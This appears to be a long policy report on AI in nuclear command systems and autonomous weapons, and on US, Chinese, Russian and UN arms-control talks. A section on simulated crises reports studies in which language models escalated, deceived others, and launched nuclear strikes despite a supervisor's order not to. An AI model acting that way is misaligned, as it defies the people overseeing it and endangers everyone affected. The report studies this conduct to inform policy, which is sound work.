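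The Chinese side took longer to agree. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the two countries had not had this agreement at their 2023 summit, but he would not explain what had changed. BusinessLIVE reports that the AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 are not believed to have covered nuclear decisions, and official talks on nuclear arms had stalled. The agreed sentence probably came from preparations for the leaders' meeting rather than from either set of talks, which is a little discouraging for supporters of working groups.

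Later accounts sometimes make the statement sound stronger than it was. A photo caption in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* says the two leaders agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in the "authorization or execution" of a launch. Execution would include the systems that transmit the order and fire the missile, which the leaders did not mention. Others shorten the commitment to "no AI in NC3". McGuire calls that "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be very useful for early warning and detection. Vaddi would not call the Lima statement an agreement, but he considers it a success that both governments' accounts included the same sentence.

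Like mismatched definitions, these exaggerations could lead to false accusations of cheating. Members of Congress might object to a Chinese early-warning radar with AI software, even though the Lima statement allows it.

### Whether Trump has reaffirmed it

As of early December 2026, the Trump administration does not appear to have publicly repeated the 2024 sentence. Sullivan said in Lima that the incoming administration had given no assurances about continuing the agreement.

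The nearest thing to a reaffirmation is the understanding that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit. He did not mention nuclear weapons in any of his versions, but a rule about "any military decisions" or "major military actions" would include a nuclear launch. However, VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding, so a future official could easily say that it never existed or that it meant something else.

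China's public statements have stayed general. Lonergan thinks Beijing's September 2026 readout, which affirmed that AI must remain under human control, echoes the 2024 Lima commitment. The readout's wording is broader because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons, but weaker because it doesn't identify any decision that a human must make. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen does not mention AI, according to the Greek news site Newsbomb, which published the full text.

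### Whether the promise costs anything

Sceptics can object that if neither government planned to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, the Lima statement required neither to give anything up. It also offered little reassurance, since an aggressive government would have promised the same.

Sullivan conceded part of this when a reporter asked how imminent the threat was. He said he wasn't suggesting that anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. He was worried about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field. He presented the sentence as a basic principle to build on.

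The statement may have been a bigger concession by Beijing than the sceptics assume. Two months earlier, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a document with a similar commitment, which the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan all endorsed. McGuire says Chinese officials are rarely willing to say anything on nuclear policy, so Beijing's reluctance probably came from not wanting to discuss the subject with Americans rather than from any plan to automate launches.

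A promise can also become harder to keep. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said his country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. A government that expects so little time may be drawn to automation, which a public promise would make harder to adopt. American and Chinese leaders usually have more time because their countries are far apart, but they have less where American forces are based near China.

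However, a promise that a government made because it required little sacrifice is also easy to drop once it requires more. Nuclear-armed states have been much less willing to accept wider restrictions. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems, and no nuclear-armed state supported it, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*. They objected that its vague language could restrict military development.

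The Lima statement did not stop or slow any weapons programme, so the sceptics are right about the arms race. The statement is more useful as an agreed text that officials can expand. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must now turn the principle into operational safeguards. For example, a nuclear commander could promise that no computer can send a valid launch order without codes that two people enter separately.

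### Bad warnings and bad advice

A nuclear strike is still under human control if a president personally orders it, even in response to an attack that software falsely detected. Before a leader decides, satellites and radars collect signals, computers classify them, and officers judge whether they show an attack. Other staff prepare possible responses. AI could help or mislead people at any of these steps.

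The best argument for using AI is that it might give leaders more time. Software can sort through large amounts of sensor data faster than people can, and may notice preparations for an attack earlier. But it can raise a false alarm or miss a real attack. Su and colleagues add that few nuclear crises have happened, so engineers have very little data for training a system to recognise one.

In the standard example of a false alarm, the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system reported an American missile attack in 1983. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, knew the system was new and didn't believe the report. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation asks what he would have done if a modern AI system had shown him dozens of simultaneous alerts, each marked high-confidence.

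How much a second alarm should raise an officer's confidence that a nuclear attack is under way depends on whether it is independent of the first. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack on a particular day. A warning system detects 99% of real attacks but raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 200. If it raises an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is about 17%. If a second, independent system with the same accuracy also raises one, the chance rises to about 98%. But if the second system uses the same software and always repeats the first one's mistakes, the chance stays at about 17%. These numbers are invented, but a real officer who treated two alarms caused by the same error as separate evidence would also be far too confident.

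People also tend to accept what a machine recommends, especially when they are in a hurry, which psychologists call automation bias. Over time, officers may mistake the computer's suggestions for their own judgement and approve each step without checking it.

A military's launch plans can make bad warnings more dangerous. The United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles after it detects an attack but before enemy warheads land. American officials suspect that China is moving toward the same option, and Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile force, has said that it can react within a few minutes. Su and colleagues note that analysts have not directly linked AI to these efforts. If either country relied on AI for such a fast decision, its officers would have little time to question a warning as Petrov did. Each side might also automate more because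 it feared that the other could react faster, so bad warnings could become an arms-race problem.

False information can also reach leaders from outside the nuclear system. Lonergan writes that in spring 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, Washington and Beijing came close to war because of a bogus intelligence report that AI had produced. Deepfakes circulated widely during the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025. A ban on AI in NC3 would not have prevented either.

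Paul Scharre and Michael Depp write in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now. They describe some work on protecting NC3 from hackers, but say most of the Pentagon's AI effort goes into planning, intelligence analysis and office work. This is only partly reassuring, because intelligence analysts also inform the president in a crisis.

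A working group on autonomous weapons could do little about missile-warning systems. Its members would probably not know how these systems work, and neither government would want to reveal its systems' weaknesses to the other. The group could still compare how each country trains people not to defer to machines, since drone operators and missile-warning officers face much the same temptation to do so.

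### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have tested how AI might behave in a crisis by asking language models, the technology behind chatbots, to play national leaders. The best-known early study, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, appeared in 2024. In each simulation, copies of one model led eight invented countries for 14 turns, while another model described the consequences of their actions. The leaders could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Some simulations began with an invasion, some with a cyberattack and some with neither.

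According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary of the results, all five models in the study tended to escalate early on, some of them suddenly and unpredictably. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear or other violent attacks were rare, though most of the models launched at least a few. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

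Xu and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2025, with 12 models and 14,400 simulations. The models included o1 and o3-mini, which reason through a problem before answering. Some models took catastrophic actions or deceived others without being instructed to, and some launched nuclear strikes after a supervisor told them not to. Better reasoning did not prevent this behavior. The result matters for launch authority because an order to wait for permission may not be enough to make a model wait.

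In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer AI models play against each other as nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one for use on or near a battlefield. Full-scale strategic attacks were rare. No model chose to surrender or withdraw, even when losing. Pravda.Ru describes the 95% more loosely, as cases of nuclear blackmail or escalation.

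These three studies don't show that models are becoming more warlike. Payne's games began with intense confrontations between two nuclear powers, while some of Rivera's simulations began with no crisis. Payne's sample is also so small that one more game without nuclear use would have lowered his figure to about 90%. None of these percentages estimates the chance of a real nuclear war.

Real command systems also differ from the simulations. A warning system is more likely to use software that classifies radar signals than a language model that makes foreign policy decisions. Real officers follow procedures, argue with each other and have families who would die in a nuclear war. A language model may respond as if the exercise were fiction, in which dramatic endings are common. Unless people play the same games under the same rules, nobody can tell whether the models are more aggressive than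 human leaders would be.

The simulations are still strong evidence against giving a language model the authority to launch. They are weaker evidence against using one for staff work, though they suggest its advice could be dangerously skewed. Lonergan warns that AI could bias a leader's choices towards escalation, and notes that some models, including China's DeepSeek, have been more inclined to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. If an official asks for five possible responses and the model lists only attacks, the official still makes the final choice but may never consider waiting.

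A more useful experiment would have experienced officers make the decisions, some with an AI adviser and some without. American and Chinese experts could run one together using an invented crisis and publicly available models, so neither side would have to reveal how its command system works.

### Nuclear weapons that steer themselves

The usual example of an autonomous nuclear delivery vehicle is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, often called a torpedo, that Russia has allegedly been developing. When Su and colleagues published their report in October 2025, experts did not think any country had an autonomous nuclear system in operation.

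A person could order a Poseidon torpedo to attack, so it might comply with the principle that humans decide when to use nuclear weapons. But the torpedo could take days to cross an ocean, and radio signals travel poorly through seawater. As with a naval drone that loses its link, news of a ceasefire might never reach it. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, but it reaches its target in about half an hour.

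Self-steering nuclear weapons could also make ordinary drones more frightening. If a country puts nuclear warheads on some of its underwater drones, its rival can't safely assume that any of the others are conventional. Pakistan faced this uncertainty with India's BrahMos missile. In an arms race, the rival would probably build more underwater sensors and drones to hunt the first country's drones, and these could also threaten the first country's missile submarines.

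Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable early goal. They add that the ban might have to cover any platform that can carry both nuclear and conventional warheads, because a government could otherwise evade it by calling its drones conventional. Members of the US Congress proposed a narrower measure in 2023, a bill to prohibit federal spending on using autonomous systems to launch nuclear weapons.

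A working group on autonomous weapons would be a sensible place to draft such a ban. Its members would first have to exclude ordinary cruise missiles, which also steer themselves but fly to a target that a person has chosen. They might ban nuclear warheads on any vehicle that can patrol, wait or change its target without new orders. Inspectors could check compliance more easily than with most limits on autonomy, because a warhead is a physical object. They could look for it with the kind of radiation detectors used under the 1987 missile treaty, although an army could still install a warhead after they left.

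The main weakness of a US-China ban is that it would not bind Russia, the country with the best-known programme. Russia has been more cautious than China about formal limits on AI in nuclear systems, according to Diário de Notícias' *China, EUA e Rússia negoceiam acordo sobre uso de IA*. Washington and Beijing could agree more easily because they would have less to give up.

### Conventional drones that hunt nuclear forces

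Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Missile submarines and mobile launchers make this possible because they are hard to find. AI could make them easier to find by combining sonar recordings, satellite images and other data. Large numbers of cheap drones could also search wide areas, which could weaken deterrence even if the drones carried no nuclear warheads.

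Suppose a country keeps four missile submarines at sea, and its rival has a 20% chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the rival has only a 0.2% chance of finding all four. If better drones and software raise the chance for each submarine to 80%, the chance of finding all four rises to 41%. Doubling the fleet to eight would lower the chance of finding every submarine to 17%, at enormous cost. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a method that finds one submarine may well find the others. Adding submarines would therefore help less, and the country might prefer to build more missile silos or prepare to launch on warning.

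Both the United States and China have reason to worry that their nuclear forces will become easier to find. In December 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States announced plans to test AI that processes sonar data to track Chinese submarines. Chinese experts at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy wrote as early as 2018 that American technology for tracking mobile launchers could one day threaten China's ability to retaliate. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that new sensors and AI might expose American submarines, and called for missiles that trucks could carry by road. This is another security dilemma, in which each country's search for its rival's forces gives the rival a reason to build more nuclear weapons.

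In a crisis, a commander who expects to lose nuclear weapons may want to use them first. Attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are especially risky because some satellites and radars serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A drone operator trying to blind China's air defences might also blind the system that warns of a nuclear attack, and Chinese leaders might assume that this was deliberate.

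In 2024 and 2025, Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that such attacks need not lead to nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the damage did not expose Russia to an immediate nuclear strike from its attacker. The same attack by the United States on China would be far more alarming. In its 2018 nuclear review, the Pentagon said that the United States itself might respond with nuclear weapons to a significant non-nuclear strategic attack.

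A working group on autonomous weapons could contribute more here than on any of the other nuclear problems. Neither navy could ask the other to keep drones away from its missile submarines without revealing their locations, and the United States is unlikely to stop looking for Chinese submarines. Rules against attacking fixed sites, such as early-warning radars, seem more realistic than rules against searching for hidden forces. Officers could also agree to keep underwater drones a certain distance from the main submarine bases in peacetime, since both sides already know where those are.

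### Red lines and other rules

Lora Saalman, who also worked on the 2025 SIPRI report, wrote in February 2026 that human control over nuclear use was an important point of agreement between Washington and Beijing. But she found that both countries were showing signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems, according to The Straits Times. The Lima statement allows this, but a promise of human control over the final decision offers less protection as AI does more of the work leading up to it.

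Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, proposed stricter rules in September 2026. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

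Jiang proposed explicit red lines barring AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. The two countries would also protect critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly endorsed his proposals or Sisson's.

Jiang's proposed ban on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons largely repeats the Lima statement in firmer language. The rule that both experts support, which would bar machines from attacking nuclear command systems on their own, is a bigger advance. A general could still order such an attack. The rule is meant to prevent unintended ones, which both governments should want to avoid anyway.

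The two sides would have to agree on what counts as a nuclear command system. Su and colleagues found that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to software and applications for command and control, while the American definition includes the wider infrastructure for detecting threats, planning and directing forces. An early-warning radar might therefore count under the American definition but not the Chinese one. Sisson's rule deals specifically with cyberattacks, so negotiators would also need to decide whether to apply it to drones.

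Neither side could easily check compliance. If malware appeared in a Chinese command network, Beijing might never learn whether an American officer or an AI agent had sent it. A log of human approvals might help, but the Pentagon would be very unlikely to show Beijing the records of a secret cyber operation. These red lines would mainly reduce accidents by requiring each military to build a human approval step into its own systems.

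SIPRI's researchers offer a wider range of options, several of which would suit bilateral talks:

- identify which features of AI systems each side finds destabilising, and how they could cause trouble in different parts of nuclear command;
- agree on principles for testing, evaluating and regularly reviewing AI in nuclear systems;
- regulate dangerous behaviour, on the model of the US-Soviet agreements on incidents at sea in 1972 and dangerous military activities in 1989;
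- publish national declarations on how each country intends to use AI in its nuclear forces.

Su and colleagues think a new forum just for AI and nuclear weapons is unrealistic while relations are so poor, and prefer to use existing bilateral and multilateral talks. But they suggest discussing human control in nuclear systems separately from the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Some officials from non-nuclear states object to the principle that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because it could seem to legitimize such decisions. According to Su and colleagues, these objections led the United States to drop a sentence on nuclear weapons from the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI. The United States and China would not face this objection in bilateral talks, since both have nuclear weapons.

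A US-China working group that took up part of this agenda could start by listing large, fixed early-warning radars as targets that need human approval. Both governments already know where most of these radars are, so they would reveal little by listing them. American and Chinese commanders might refuse a complete ban on attacking these radars, since some also help to fight a conventional war. Requiring a person to approve each attack would restrict commanders less, and would at least prevent a drone from choosing such a target by itself.

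## Two powers, three powers or the United Nations

The United States and China could start a working group on autonomous weapons without any other country's agreement, and it could deal with most accidents between their own forces. It could not bind Russia, which is using AI-guided drones in the war in Ukraine. Including Russia would help most with nuclear risks, but it would bring that war into the talks. The United Nations offers the widest membership, but its main forum for these weapons works by consensus, so any of 128 countries can block a decision.

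The table gives a rough judgement of what each format could deliver.

| Task | United States and China | The same two with Russia | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for drones that meet in the western Pacific | Best placed | Adds little there | Could extend the rules to other navies later |
| Protecting early-warning radars, banning self-steering nuclear weapons | Leaves out the best-known programme | Best placed | Some members object to discussing nuclear use at all |
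| Caps on numbers or range | Each would worry about producers outside the group | Fewer producers outside, but one member is at war | Widest coverage and hardest to agree |
| Law on which weapons are illegal | Could bind only two countries | Could bind only three | Best placed |

### Two powers

Two governments can meet as soon as both want to, and American and Chinese officers who deal with safety at sea already do. Neither government wants a war that starts because a patrol vessel lost its radio link. A rule on how close unmanned vessels may come to each other near the Spratly Islands would work just as well without Russia. A small group also has fewer people who could leak the discussions, which is important if officers are to talk about how their weapons fail.

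A two-country cap on numbers would be harder to accept. South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany are all developing AI-based weapons, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of Guardian reporting. Russia, Israel and Ukraine are too. American planners would question a limit that leaves Russia free to build, and Chinese planners would have the same concern about Japan.

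Washington already makes this argument about nuclear weapons. In an essay published in February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that limits on the United States and Russia alone can no longer maintain a stable peace, because China's arsenal is growing fast and in secret. *Back from the Brink?*, an annotated bibliography from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarises the essay (Peczeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026). It would be awkward for Rubio's department to negotiate a cap on drones with China alone. The objection is weak against rules for encounters, because keeping a navy's ships at a distance from Chinese vessels gives Russia no advantage.

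### What Russia would add, and why it is difficult

Russia and the United States have by far the largest nuclear arsenals. Russia also has the best-known programme for a self-steering nuclear torpedo, so a ban on such weapons would mean little without Russia. Russian officers know more than Chinese officers about how AI-guided drones behave in combat. They also have decades of practice with the agreements that a working group would copy, such as those on incidents at sea (1972) and risk reduction centres (1987).

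The war in Ukraine makes Russia an awkward member. Russia would be giving up weapons that it is using now, while the United States and China would mostly be giving up plans. Even exchanging information could harm Ukraine, which has some American equipment. If American officers explained how their drones cope with jamming, Russia could use the explanation against Ukrainian forces. European governments would also object. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that on the day the three leaders met in Shenzhen, European allies gathered in Berlin to show support for Ukraine, indignant that Europe had been left out.

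Russia may have little interest in arms control. Peczeli's bibliography cites a 2026 study by Nicolò Fasola and Derek Averre, who found that Russia, in important documents, treats deterrence as the core of its defence policy and gives arms control less and less weight.

China has consistently refused three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because it has only hundreds of warheads, while the United States and Russia each have several thousand. Washington would dislike an equal ceiling for all three, which would either let China build several times what it has or require very deep American and Russian cuts. Ceilings in proportion to today's arsenals would keep China permanently behind, which Beijing would dislike.

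Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar whose 2025 article Peczeli and colleagues summarise, describes a tradition in which Beijing puts building its forces ahead of reassuring others, is highly secretive, and sees arms control as a way for others to restrain China. He thinks Beijing needs to change these beliefs as its arsenal grows.

Only part of this applies to autonomous weapons. China can't argue that its arsenal is small when its factories make most of the world's small civilian drones, but the habit of secrecy would carry over completely.

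### The three-power declaration

The declaration the three leaders issued in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, has four points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, according to the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the leaders "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Under the same point, the three governments are to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

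The nuclear clause contains nothing else. The declaration does not mention AI or autonomous weapons, set a timetable for the dialogue, or name the officials who would run it. Putin told reporters afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, came closest to describing a mechanism when he said that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level.

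The promised dialogue could still cover part of the subject. A discussion of nuclear risks would include drones that attack early-warning radars and torpedoes that cross an ocean out of contact. Beijing might be more willing to discuss these than warhead numbers. Li Bin, another Chinese scholar, writes that his colleagues worry a good deal about new technologies accidentally starting a nuclear war, and he suggests exploring this with the United States.

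Ordinary autonomous weapons would fit badly into the dialogue. A swarm that sinks landing craft in the Taiwan Strait is a nuclear risk only in the sense that any war between nuclear powers is one, and diplomats who specialise in warheads would have little to say about how to test it. The clause also makes preventing nuclear proliferation a second purpose of the dialogue, so a single crisis over Iran or North Korea could take up every meeting. The three governments would do better to limit the dialogue to a short list of nuclear-related systems and leave the rest to the US-China military talks. They have not yet announced a first meeting.

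### How one country can stop the CCW

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has five protocols, each on one category of weapon. The most recent, from 2003, covers clearing unexploded munitions. The last one to ban a type of weapon outright was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. States that want rules on autonomous weapons have mostly hoped for a sixth protocol.

The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if none of the 128 objects. If each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all 128 would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. For three governments it would be 97%. In practice, governments watch each other and few will hold up a conference alone over a minor point, so the rule gives most power to a government that is willing to object alone.

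On the opening day of the Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva in November 2026, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, join the debate, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. Without consensus the conference had no agenda, and delegates ended the day still trying to resolve the dispute.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

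Delegates had three proposed timetables for talks on AI weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028*, 2026). The United States proposed five more years of work on a document that would not be legally binding.

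By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, on the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The wording then shrank in stages, which Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, sets out almost by the hour:

- On Thursday evening the main parts of Schialer's text were in square brackets, the diplomats' mark for words in dispute. Someone had offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
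- On Friday afternoon the text spoke of a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
- At about two on Saturday morning it proposed to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with no promise that the instrument would be binding.
- By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Magnus Løvold publishes with Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his account is partisan. But the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed its central point when he told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak.

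Under the final decision, the GGE, the convention's expert group, has two years to develop an instrument by consensus. It can also recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol. A News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding text was "still open". It is, but both the recommendation and any later decision to act on it would need consensus, so any government that objected to the word "negotiate" in 2026 can object again in 2028.

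### What the main players want

**The United States** holds that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons and that no new treaty is necessary. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) summarises the working paper the US submitted on November 4. In it, the US argues that governments could adopt non-binding rules faster than a treaty and update them as technology changes. It also argues that a treaty would create one set of laws for the countries that ratified it and another for everyone else. It denies that anyone has shown these weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and argues that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians.

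Like Trump's officials, the Biden administration held this position. In 2023, the State Department said it was not the right time to negotiate a binding instrument and worried that a treaty would hold back useful technology in the countries that obeyed it, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The worry about countries that obey a ban is reasonable, because compliance would be hard to check. The argument about speed is weaker, since the American proposal would have taken five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can agree on a treaty in fifteen months. Existing law does apply, but governments disagree about whether it requires human control over these weapons, so treating it as sufficient lets each government apply its own interpretation.

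Russia led the opposition. Its delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. The United States was the other main objector, but diplomats told the Guardian they thought the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept, while the Russians had deliberately obstructed the talks.

**China's** position is the hardest to determine. It abstained in the General Assembly votes on the subject in 2025 and 2026, but in Geneva it was among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, according to Antena 3. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Beijing risks little by maintaining it. If the protocol banned only weapons that met all five of China's 2022 criteria, China could sign it without cancelling any weapon it is known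 to be building. If Russia blocked the protocol, China would still get credit for having been willing to accept it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user can't predict and those designed or used to target people, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users will probably not know who or what a weapon will strike, or when and where. This is a fair description of a swarm searching a town, but it fits a ship's missile defence much less well, which is one reason the ICRC doesn't ask for a total ban.

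Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and complains that the GGE's text does not cover them. It called the November decision a "watered-down mandate".

### The votes in New York and the summits on military AI

The General Assembly decides by majority and no country has a veto, so its votes show how many countries support a proposal. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted in favour and Russia against.

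In December 2025 a similar resolution passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. This time the United States voted no, as did Russia, Israel, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea, and China abstained. Bruun and colleagues attribute the American switch partly to the change of administration and partly to rising tensions and objections to the text.

On October 29, 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee voted again on a resolution calling for negotiations, which passed 163 to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed it, and China abstained again.

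The majority has barely changed in three years, so persuading more small countries would make little difference. Washington's was the only important vote that changed, and it could presumably change back. The three powers also don't always vote alike. When the Assembly passed a separate resolution on military AI in December 2025, by 167 to 5, the United States and Russia voted against it, while China neither opposed it nor abstained.

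First China and then the United States stopped endorsing the documents from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Both countries endorsed a brief call to action at The Hague in February 2023. The Dutch had not invited Russia. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed the final document but China did not. In A Coruña in February 2026, neither country endorsed it. The documents became more concrete over the same period, which may have discouraged governments from endorsing them, but the arrival of a new American president is at least as good an explanation for the US decision in 2026.

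### Would a great-power group unblock the UN talks?

Supporters of talks among the main powers can point to two treaties. In 1967 American and Soviet negotiators submitted identical drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva, and the treaty was ready for signature the following year. They did the same with the Biological Weapons Convention in 1971. In both cases the wider negotiations had stalled until the two superpowers agreed, and then moved quickly. The objectors in the CCW today are again a few powerful states, so a text agreed by the United States, Russia and China would probably get through in a single session.

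The week of the Review Conference was a small test of the idea, and contact between the leaders did not end the deadlock. Trump, Xi and Putin met on the Thursday, while their diplomats were arguing in Geneva. Two nights later, Russia still refused to accept the word "negotiate". The American delegation told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week, but it still would not commit to a binding treaty.

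It was a weak test, since nobody had asked the leaders to settle the mandate. But if the Russian delegation did lack instructions, a working group with officials from all three capitals could have obtained them in time. This assumes that the Russian government wanted to agree and had merely failed to tell its diplomats, which is doubtful.

### Or would it weaken the rules?

Campaigners fear that the main producers would use a group of their own to write rules that suit them, or to keep everyone else waiting. The biological treaty also supports this fear. An earlier British draft would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a state had used biological weapons. The superpowers' draft sent complaints to the Security Council, where either of them could veto an inquiry. The convention was agreed quickly but without the means to enforce it.

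More recent evidence comes from the GGE, where diplomats said on September 4, 2026, the last day of its talks, that American and Russian objections might prevent any agreement (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The group did adopt a report, but only after American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending it. According to the news agency RBC-Ukraine, they removed a requirement that a person check targets preselected by AI before a strike. That requirement was close to what Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in November, that humans should be involved in military decisions.

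The two delegations weakened the text inside a UN process, in front of more than a hundred other governments, so they did not need a private group to do it. But a private group would let them agree on the weaker wording beforehand and present it as the most that anyone could get. With three members, the wording would probably be weaker still, because each would remove whatever restricted its own programme. The American delegation's mention of the Xi-Trump talks also shows how a government can cite a bilateral understanding while declining a binding agreement.

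The campaigners therefore have the better case on bans and definitions, where the producers' interests conflict with most other countries', but a much weaker one on encounters at sea and warnings after accidents. Washington and Beijing have no reason to want a weak rule on lost radio links, and a good one would not harm Austria. A group that kept to such subjects, and sent its results to the GGE for others to use, would be hard to use as a delaying tactic. The two governments could also promise in its founding document not to cite the group as a reason to postpone work in Geneva. The promise would be easy to include, and breaking it would embarrass the government responsible.

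### Going ahead without the main producers

Some treaty supporters have lost patience with the CCW. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published just before the conference, Verity Coyle accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus to prevent progress. The day the conference ended, the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risks, published a statement titled *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration: We must take the issue elsewhere* (2026).

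The convention itself offers a way round the veto. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 any state may propose a new protocol in writing. The Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if a majority agrees, he must call a negotiating conference that is open to every country. A majority of the 128 parties is 65. By August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. That would be just enough if all of them agreed to a conference, but some might not want to confront the United States and Russia over it.

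States could also negotiate outside the CCW. They could use the General Assembly, which includes countries that have no diplomats in Geneva, or work outside the UN, as they did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bruun and colleagues found that in 2025 most governments still preferred the CCW but were waiting to see what the Review Conference produced.

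The United States, Russia and China have not joined the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which was negotiated at a conference the General Assembly convened in 2017. The same three countries would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty could still make the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use, and it would give smaller countries a clear rule. But it would not restrict the forces most likely to meet in the South China Sea, so Washington and Beijing would need their own rules for those encounters.

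## Spread to other states and armed groups

Restraint by the United States, China and Russia would probably slow the spread of large autonomous weapons, such as unmanned warships, because few countries can build them. It would have much less effect on small attack drones, because most of their parts are civilian goods, much of the software is free, and Turkey, Israel, Iran and Ukraine all make their own. A joint US-Chinese rule on parts could limit how many drones an army builds in a year, but it would do little to stop an armed group that wants a few hundred.

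Autonomous weapons spread by three routes. Governments and companies export finished weapons, suppliers sell parts that the buyer assembles, and engineers copy software and know-how, sometimes from a wrecked weapon. Customs officers may well notice a large drone but will probably miss a parcel of motors, and they can do nothing about software that someone has already published.

### Libya in 2020

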